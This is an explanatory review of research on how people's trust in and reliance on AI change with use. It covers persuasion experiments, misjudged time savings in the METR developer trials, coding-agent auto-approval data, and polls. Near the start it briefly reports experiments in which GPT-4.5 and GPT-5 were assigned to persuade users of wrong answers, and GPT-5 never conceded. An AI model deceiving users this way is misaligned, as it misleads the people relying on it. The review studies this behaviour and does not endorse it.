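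In other ways, the experiments made learning harder than it usually is. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers or let them look anything up. Conversations in Experiment 1 averaged little more than a minute, and the AI tried to persuade people of its assigned answer. Users with money or health at stake may be more careful, and they have months to notice a pattern.

Knowing a subject may protect people less than one might hope. Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were more resistant.

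Newer models may also give users fewer signs that something is wrong. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which sometimes gave up a false claim when a student challenged it. On the questions that Experiment 4 kept, GPT-4.5 gave up the wrong answer in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend one. Experiment 4 used GPT-5, which never gave up its assigned answer in 702 conversations.

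The findings on missing feedback probably apply best to factual questions whose answers people don't know and never check. Reliance on AI for these questions may stay near its starting level for years, whether that level is too high or too low. When mistakes are immediately obvious, people may adjust after only a few dozen uses. Most participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment, which typically took about nine minutes, learned to correct for an overconfident AI.

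## Early adopters and the time they think AI saves

In the experiments on bad advisers, the researchers decided who got AI advice. Outside experiments, people usually choose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who expect the most from a new tool tend to try it first. Early users as a group can therefore expect too much of it even if the public's expectations are realistic on average.

### Why early users expect too much

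Suppose an AI tool is equally useful to everyone. People's estimates of its quality form a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of σ, and those with the highest estimates adopt it first. The average user then overestimates its quality by

σ × h / p

where p is the share of people who use the tool and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that separates users from non-users. The table gives the results for a standard deviation of 10 points.

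| Share of people using the tool | Users' average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 23 points |
| 16% | 15 points |
| 50% | 8 points |
| 84% | 3 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

The top 16% thus overrate the tool by about 1.5 standard deviations and the top half by about 0.8. As use spreads from 16% to 50% of people, average overconfidence among users almost halves, even though nobody has learned anything. The original users still overestimate the tool by 15 points, but the newcomers overestimate it by less than 5, which lowers the average. A researcher comparing user surveys from two different years could easily mistake this drop for learning, so it is better to follow the same people over time.

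The effect is weaker if the tool helps some people more than others, because some of the optimists are then right. If real differences explain half of the variance in people's estimates, the 16% with the highest estimates overestimate the tool by about 8 points instead of 15. The effect is also weaker if people adopt the tool for reasons other than their own estimates, such as an employer's instructions.

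Overconfidence can also rise as use spreads. If publicity raised everyone's estimate by 10 points, and this increased the share of people using AI from 16% to 50%, the average user's overestimate would grow from 15 points to 18. When pessimists quit after a few bad answers, the remaining users are more optimistic on average.

### Time saved on simple tasks

The calculation assumes that people are right on average before they start, but their estimates of how much time AI saves may be wrong on average. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with samples of American adults recruited to represent the population, so an excess of enthusiasts is unlikely to explain the results. The studies used 12 types of short task, each with an easy and a harder version, such as adding two numbers or seven, or naming one Olympic medallist or five. The AI was GPT-4o,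 in a chat window on the task page.

In Study 1, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chatbot whenever they liked. They used it for 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for only 33%. The gap was wider for easy tasks (38% versus 20%). Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time, and people who used it reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone.

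Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But participants stated a preference, which isn't quite the same as predicting their use, and the chatbot was directly below the answer box. Some participants prompted it out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

Study 2 compared expected and actual time savings. One group of 600 people predicted how long tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with at least one prompt to the chatbot per task.

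| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved | 56 seconds | 8 seconds |

The measured saving was small enough to be due to chance, and easy tasks took 10 seconds longer with AI. Participants judged their own speed well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. They seem to have overlooked the work of using it, which took an average of 49 seconds for writing prompts and 38 seconds for dealing with the replies. They expected help from a highly intelligent person to save much less time than AI, only 11 seconds.

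The measured saving may understate how much time people save in ordinary use, because participants had to consult the chatbot even when they knew the answer. Someone who used it only for tasks they found hard would probably save more.

Study 3 tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Of its 592 participants, some did two tasks with AI, some did two alone and the rest filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, while those who had started alone used it for 27.7%. The group that started alone used AI no less than the questionnaire group did, so the difference came from having used it earlier.

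People who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. In fact, people who chose AI for the easy tasks took 7 seconds longer on average than those who worked alone.

Yu and colleagues found that a slow experience with AI made it look faster to users, the opposite of what the standard learning model predicts, but their study covered only two tasks and a few minutes. Some participants may have kept doing what they had just been doing and then thought of reasons for it. The study shows that a little experience can fail to correct the misjudgement, but not whether the misjudgement would keep growing over months of use.

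Lower effort may be part of the explanation. The same team's companion study, Yu, Cheng and colleagues' *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), involved 1,237 people and similar tasks. AI did not significantly reduce average completion time, but it reduced reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. If people judge speed partly by how hard they worked, each use of AI will bias their estimate of the time it saves, and more use will make them more confident in that estimate.

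In the most striking case, a logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but using it added almost two minutes because GPT-4o's long answers were hard to follow. Across all the tasks, neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use predicted how far people misjudged the time saved.

### Experienced programmers

Professionals have also misjudged how much time AI saves them in their normal work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants developed open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had worked on their projects for five years on average.

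The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

For work that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they estimated that it had taken 80 minutes, but it had actually taken 119. Economics experts had predicted 61 minutes, and machine learning experts 62.

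The slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and the true figure could be anywhere from 102 to 139 minutes. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings, since these developers knew their code unusually well. But even 102 minutes is well above what the developers believed.

The trial barely changed the developers' minds. Their average estimate moved only 4 of the 43 percentage points needed to match the result. Each developer did about eight tasks with AI allowed. If those tasks had given them accurate evidence, the standard formula for updating beliefs implies that they weighted their prior belief as heavily as about 75 tasks. They may well have had strong priors, because most had already used language models for tens or hundreds of hours. But they had probably never measured how long that work would have taken without AI.

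The slowdown is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect. In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger.

The reason it gives is a selection effect. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A trial like this underrepresents the tasks on which AI helps most, as well as enthusiasts, who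 are overrepresented in surveys of AI users.

METR therefore describes the new data as only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown. The results also don't show whether developers now judge that effect more accurately than they did in 2025.

### Why users don't find out

Time saved is the difference between how long a task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it, but the user sees only the first. Developers in the first METR trial recorded their time on every task and still misjudged AI's effect, because no task was timed both with and without AI.

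Suppose a report would take someone 60 minutes without AI, but she thinks it would take 90. If she finishes it in 70 minutes with AI, she believes she has saved 20 minutes, but she has actually lost 10. Writing more reports with AI won't correct her guess of 90. Writing the same report again without AI won't help much either, because she has already worked out what to say.

An early adopter could test whether AI saves her time by flipping a coin before each task to decide whether to use it. Suppose AI cuts her time by 20% and about two-thirds of her tasks take between 0.55 and 1.8 times as long as a typical one. She would need about 58 tasks with AI and 58 without for the saving to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling a real effect from chance. At one task per working day, that would take more than five months. If AI made her three times as fast, she would need only about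 five tasks in total. So users can discover very large savings on their own, but most will struggle to tell a modest saving from a modest loss.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. Someone might use it to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but she hasn't saved nine hours if she wouldn't have built it without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first METR trial was measuring a slowdown among other developers.

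These figures probably overrepresent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and is confident that both overstated their gains.

Some of the extra work AI creates falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' output continued to benefit from AI up to May 2026, but bugs and code review time grew several times faster than those benefits. A developer who finishes early may not notice that a colleague now spends longer checking her code. This may help explain why *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that perceived effects on productivity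 were more positive than measured ones.

Other people's experience can be a poor guide too. In a randomised trial reported in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), AI saved participants 20% of their time overall. Product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while designers saved time only on the most complex one. A designer who believed a product manager's account could therefore expect to save time on the simpler tasks, where designers in the trial saved none.

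### Judging one's own work

People can also misjudge the quality of work they do with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. Participants expected to get 16.0 right on average but got 13.0, slightly fewer than the 13.7 that ChatGPT averaged alone. Their estimates became less accurate after the test, when they still hadn't been told the answers. They then thought they had got 16.5 right, and their estimate of ChatGPT's score without human help rose from 16.5 to 17.7.

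In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people extra pay for accurate estimates of their scores, and only some of them had ChatGPT. Those with it overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and those without it by 3.9. This casts doubt on the claim in Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that AI causes the overestimate.

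The group with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than the other group, and its average estimate of its own score was 3.5 points higher than the other group's. People may therefore have a fair idea of how much AI helps, even if they overrate the finished work. If so, overconfidence would do little harm when they decide whether to use AI, but more when they decide whether to check its answers.

In the first study, people who said they had more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was only 0.21, so this knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in the errors. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on using AI in practice and on judging it critically, had no significant link with the errors.

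The same correlation could arise because some people rate themselves highly at everything. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they used a language model nor how well they did a science task with it. A workshop improved how they used the model but hardly changed their self-ratings. So there is little evidence that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their own work, but people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be no better at it than anyone else.

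### Knowing one's own ability

To decide whether to follow an AI's advice, people need to know how good they are without it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested how much this matters in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026). They gave 732 people the same task as Kovach and colleagues, judging without feedback whether people in photographs were over 21. Two-thirds saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than 94% of people working alone.

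Without AI, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 percentage points higher than average accuracy. AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points from about 65%. Less accurate people gained more from AI, as did people whose confidence was closer to their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more. People who were weak at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

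Overconfident people lost out more when the AI was right, because they ignored good advice, and underconfident people lost out more when it was wrong. People rely on AI less when they overrate themselves and more when they overrate the AI, so someone who overrates both by the same amount will still choose correctly between them. If she then learns about her own mistakes but not the AI's, she may start to rely on it too much.

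Caplin and colleagues also estimated how AI affects inequality, which they measured as the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The gap was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 with it. In a simulation in which everyone judged their own ability perfectly, AI reduced the gap to 2.3 points. Nobody in the experiment received training in self-assessment, so it is unclear whether training could achieve this.

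The pattern also appears among experts, though less clearly. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed chest X-ray assessments by 227 radiologists. AI reduced their error rate only from 9.9% to 9.4%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more from AI. This link had the same direction in all 15 of Martin's further checks, some of which used much smaller samples, but was not statistically significant in nine. Martin is one of Caplin's co-authors, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

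### When judgement improves

People don't always overestimate how much AI helps. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelance developers did the same short programming task. Those with Copilot were 56% faster, but on average estimated their productivity gain at 35%. The true effect could have been anywhere from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been about right.

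Experience also improves judgement when people get clear feedback. Students relied less on a bad adviser once Jones and colleagues told them the right answers, and most of Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials. People in those experiments could see from each result whether the AI was right, but users can't tell as directly from a finished task whether AI saved them time. Practice may also make people faster with AI, so an estimate of time saved that is too high at first could become accurate even if the user never revises it.

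Learning about other people's mistakes may also help. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey. METR leans towards the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the misjudgement in the 2025 trial. But they may have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with the work they do.

An employer could give its staff similar evidence by timing a random selection of tasks with and without AI and publishing the results, but this might not change how much they use AI. *The Belief Update Gate* points out that after feedback, people may leave their estimate unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing their behavior. Someone who learns that AI saves her no time may also have a good reason to keep using it if it makes the work less tiring.

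## Programmers and coding agents

Programmers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, but they can run its code to see whether it works. Many now use coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands with little supervision. The companies that sell these agents log every session, so they can see how people's reliance changes over hundreds of uses.

### Students and GitHub Copilot

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students in San Diego as they learned to use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. About half had never used it. The students filled in a six-item trust questionnaire before and after an 80-minute lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, and again after a ten-day project in which each used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. The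 last two surveys also asked whether their trust had changed.

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| After the project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

Trust fell more often after the project than after the lecture, but participants' average agreement that they trusted Copilot overall rose from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Changes this small could be due to chance.

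If people's expectations are about right, good and bad surprises should roughly balance, as they did after the project. The lecture was a less balanced test because its exercise was small and, as Shah and colleagues warn, students may have taken the instructor's introduction as an endorsement.

Of the students whose trust fell after the project, 54% mentioned wrong code, and the same share said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do parts of the work by hand. But 29% of those whose trust rose also said it needed a competent programmer for this. Students could therefore learn about the tool's limits and still trust it more. The study didn't measure how much of Copilot's code students accepted, so it can't show whether their reliance changed.

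### From approving steps to watching

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used this full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

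Anthropic concludes that people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Someone who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next action. Once she stops approving each one, she has to watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users rely on the agent more but still oversee it.

The news site The Decoder was less impressed, reporting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. If the whole rise in interruptions came from users switching to auto-approval, and the rates within auto-approved and other sessions never changed, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest. In later Anthropic data, one instruction led to about ten actions on average. At that rate, a user who switched would replace roughly 1,000 approvals with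 21 interruptions in every 100 turns, though she may not have read everything she approved.

The rise could also be unrelated to closer watching. As Anthropic points out, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also give the agent more work per turn. If their turns lasted 1.8 times as long as beginners' turns, they would interrupt no more often per minute.

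Users sometimes interrupt a coding agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help. To find out whether experienced users supervise well, researchers would need to know how many mistakes those users miss.

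Anthropic also argues that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. This is weak evidence of under-reliance. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured how long a person would need, not how long the AI runs. A 50% chance of failure is also a good reason for users to keep checking the work.

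*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Before giving agents more autonomy, developers want them to be reliable, but also want limits on what they can do, a clear view of their actions and a way to undo those actions. A vendor could therefore increase reliance by adding an undo button, even if users' opinions of the agent's accuracy stayed the same.

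### Longer use and better results

In the March edition of its Economic Index, which reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared newer users with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The conversations came from one week in February and covered all kinds of work, most commonly programming. Longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, type of use and country.

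Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it might have recognised a larger share of experienced users' successes. Those users may state their goals more clearly, or be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted. If Claude were equally generous to everyone, its judgments would have little effect on the comparison.

Both groups had access to the same models that week, so better models can't explain the gap. Dropout might explain it, because Anthropic couldn't observe people who had signed up early and since given up. The early users may also have been more technically skilled from the start.

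People who had used Claude longer were less likely to hand it a whole task and more likely to work through the task with it over several rounds. Coding work was moving from Claude's chat product to Claude Code at the time, and the users most eager to hand over whole tasks may have moved with it, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict the rise in auto-approval. A forecast based on only one of these products could get the direction of change wrong.

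### Knowing the task

Users can also do better because they know more about the task, however long they have used AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task from novice to expert, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

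Claude judged success here too, but the strictest measure also required evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28% to 33% of the time. Novice sessions achieved at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91% to 92% for the higher-rated sessions. These comparisons adjust for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user had a software job. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the subject helped almost as much as mastery.

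Experts also handed over more work at a time. One instruction led to about 12 actions in a typical expert session and 5 in a novice one. On average, people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without getting any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A novice who gives up after a bad start may never see what the agent can do with better instructions, which is how a belief trap begins. However, the data show only that novices abandoned those sessions, and many may have tried again the next day.

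Some of the link between expertise and success may be circular, because both ratings come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session full of misunderstandings could make the user look like a novice. Experts may also run more tests, which would make their successes easier to verify.

People who know a project well seem to check an agent's work more carefully. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. A project's core developers reviewed the changes in more depth, while peripheral developers tended to accept them even when checks were incomplete. People who check least see the least evidence of where an agent fails, so they may be slow to correct mistaken beliefs about it.

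### Four causes of one curve

Auto-approval seems to rise because users see the agent succeed, learn to trust it more and stop approving each step. But it could also rise because dissatisfied users leave, models improve or settings change.

The whole rise in auto-approval could be due to sceptical users leaving. The autonomy figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to average about five a day, which few sceptics would do. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share of auto-approved sessions will rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

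Better models are another possible explanation, because a user's 750th session comes months after her first and often involves a newer model. Anthropic doubts that this explains everything. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth instead of jumping with each new model. But a sudden improvement could still lead to a gradual rise in reliance, because users need time to discover that a new model is better.

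Every new user starts out approving each action because that is the default setting. Some may want auto-approval from the first day but take weeks to find the option. A vendor could also change the default or make the option easier to find, and auto-approval would then rise even if nobody's opinion of the agent had changed.

Statistical adjustments can't fully separate these causes. Time since sign-up is the observation date minus the sign-up date, so to compare people with different amounts of experience, a researcher has to vary either the observation date, which changes the models, or the sign-up date, which changes the kind of people who joined. Counting sessions instead of days avoids this problem, but the people with the most sessions have chosen to use the agent heavily.

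Complete histories of individual users, including those who left, would help most. If people are learning, they should respond to results, for example by going back to approving each step after the agent breaks something. The other three explanations don't predict this. The histories would also show whether most people relax their supervision gradually or change the setting once and leave it.

Experiments could isolate the other causes:

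- **Better models:** a vendor could keep a random group of users on the old model for a few weeks after a release and compare their reliance with everyone else's.
- **Default settings:** it could randomly give new users different defaults, with safeguards against damage. If the two groups still behaved differently after hundreds of sessions, the default would matter more than experience.

The June expertise study can't show how individual users changed over time, because its 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 people answered both times. The engineers reported a shift from writing code to checking it. But only current users of AI assistants could take part, so the second survey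 excluded anyone who had stopped using them.

### What developers say they trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers each year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while the share with a favourable view of them fell from 72% to 60%. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% had a favourable view.

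Stack Overflow suggests that the novelty of AI was wearing off and programmers were judging it more practically. However, each survey reaches different people and the results depend heavily on who answers, so the fall in favourable views doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. In 2025, 16% of respondents neither used AI nor planned to. If none of them viewed it favourably, about 71% of the other respondents did.

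Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers had some trust in AI's output in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but the answer choices had changed. Its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) let developers choose degrees of trust or distrust in the accuracy of AI output, and found that 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. The 2026 survey also asked how much people trusted AI output, but most of the answer choices described conditions for trusting it.

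| When developers trust AI output (2026) | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The 87% includes everyone except those who answered "not for most work tasks" and the few who were unsure or didn't use AI. A developer who distrusts AI code until she has tested it could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026 without changing her mind.

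Use of agents rose faster than favourable opinion. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that agent use almost doubled to 59% within a year, though developers still mostly monitored their agents at work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers using AI wrote code with it in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Daily users were more favourable than developers overall (71% versus 62%), but people who like AI are also more likely to use it every day.

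Only 7% of developers trust AI with important decisions, yet the heaviest Claude Code users let it run without approval in over 40% of sessions. These figures are compatible because a developer can let an agent work alone, then test the code before using it. Anthropic notes that checking an answer in law, medicine or finance can take much more effort. People in those fields may therefore take longer than programmers to learn when they can rely on AI.

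## The public in panels and polls

Unlike programmers, the general public uses AI for many things that are hard to check. Far more people use it than two years ago, but polls suggest they don't like it any better.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese edition of its September conference recap, gives a total of 1.2 billion users. The company had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The totals overlap because some people use both products. A monthly count also gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who asks fifty a day.

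CTV News quotes OpenAI's explanation for the growth: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." If that were the main reason, confidence should have risen along with use.

### What the polls found

The best direct comparison comes from a research project that surveyed American adults in late 2024 and again in July 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives these results:

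| | Late 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a major AI tool | 50% | 72% |
| Use AI for personal purposes | 45% | 68% |
| Use AI for work (employed adults) | 32% | 44% |
| Are confident that AI will act in the public interest | 46% | 46% |
| Are angry about AI | 19% | 30% |

Each survey had about 5,000 respondents. They came from online panels that people choose to join, so they may use AI more than the average American, even though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

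Other polls also show rising use without more favorable opinions. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier, a difference that could be due to chance. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults held that view in October. Our World in Data (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

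Most of these questions don't measure how dependable people think AI is. Someone can fear for her job because she finds an assistant very accurate. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as the share of all adults (50%).

Opinions of what AI can do have improved a little, even as general attitudes have stayed negative. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at driving a car fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who think it is worse at giving financial advice fell by six. The share who think AI is better than people hardly changed, and Americans rated AI below people on every task in both surveys.

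People are much more reluctant to let AI make decisions about other people. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let it make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part. About a third (34%) would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole.

Hardly anyone has seen AI help decide a parole case, so these answers reflect expectations rather than experience. They may also have little to do with the AI's accuracy. Someone who believes that only a person should be answerable for keeping another person in prison would reject even an AI shown to make no errors.

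### Why repeated polls can't show learning

A poll that reaches new people each time shows how the average has changed, but not who changed their mind. In both Rutgers surveys, 46% of respondents were confident. The result would be the same if nobody had changed their mind, or if everyone who was confident in 2024 had lost confidence and an equal number of other people had gained it.

In the Rutgers results, average confidence was flat, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The two groups had access to the same products, so experience of AI's accuracy is unlikely to have moved them in opposite directions. The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely reason. A forecaster would be wrong to read the flat average as evidence that experience has no effect, or the fall among Democrats as disappointment with chatbots.

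Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because people who like AI may use it more, as with the daily users in Stack Overflow's survey. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026, 23% of heavy users answered positively about AI and 34% negatively, compared with 11% and 46% of non-users.

Even if experience caused the whole difference, its effect would barely show in national polls. If 22% of the public went from not using AI to using it heavily, the positive share would rise by less than three percentage points, and bad news about AI could easily cancel that out. So flat polls are weak evidence against learning as well.

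The same problem affects claims about what users know. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would give on true-or-false questions. Daily users scored 49%, but 82% of them said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, said that use seems to raise confidence faster than knowledge, but daily users may have been more confident before they tried AI. Users can also learn which of their tasks an assistant does badly without learning how it works.

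Changes in wording also spoil comparisons, as they did in Stack Overflow's surveys. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) notes that before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. Studies described as "longitudinal" may not follow the same people. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) uses the word for a survey of universities that asked a stable set of questions over three years but relied partly on a new sample each time.

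### Six surveys of the same people

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a psychology research institute in Germany, ran one in the United States with six surveys, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. According to *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), the study recruited mainly AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded non-users who did not intend to start.

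The researchers measured willingness to delegate by asking people how much AI help they would want with each of eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional, on a four-point scale. In *Handing over the Pen?*, Luther and Kimmerle analysed the first survey, of 1,007 people. Those who found AI more trustworthy or more humanlike were willing to delegate more. Those who thought it more intelligent were not more willing once the analysis controlled for the other factors, so believing that AI is capable may not be enough to make people hand over their writing.

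The later results come from a second-hand account, WRKdefined's podcast episode *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*. It describes a study with six surveys over ten months and more than 1,000 American participants. The episode does not name the study, but the design and the two main subjects match those of Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline in delegation was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The episode's abstract gives no figures, so the size of the decline is unclear.

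In January 2026, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* listed several analyses as still in progress. One of them, which Ehrhardt describes in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, could test the learning model fairly directly. It would compare each person with her own average over the six surveys to see, for example, whether someone who trusts her favourite AI more than usual in January is more willing to delegate to it in March. This would remove lasting differences between people, such as a general fondness for technology, but not every other explanation, because her favourite AI may be a different product by March.

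### What dropout could do

About half the panel dropped out before the end. Henestrosa counts 514 people in the last survey, while Ehrhardt counts 434, perhaps because he left out incomplete or unsuitable answers.

Dropout alone could explain the apparent growth in AI use within the panel, where the share of users rose from 76% to 89%. Henestrosa's figures imply 766 users and 241 non-users at the start, and 459 users and 55 non-users at the end. If 60% of the users and 23% of the non-users had stayed, the share would have risen just as much without anyone starting to use AI. Some people surely did start, but the two percentages can't show how many.

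The fall in willingness to delegate could have a similar cause. People who left the panel were better educated, averaging about 4.6 on a six-point scale compared with 4.15 for those who stayed. Suppose they were also more willing to delegate, averaging 2.6 out of 4 compared with 2.4 for those who stayed. The panel's average would then fall from 2.5 to 2.4 even if nobody changed their mind. If instead the people who left were losing interest in AI, the true fall would be larger than the recorded one.

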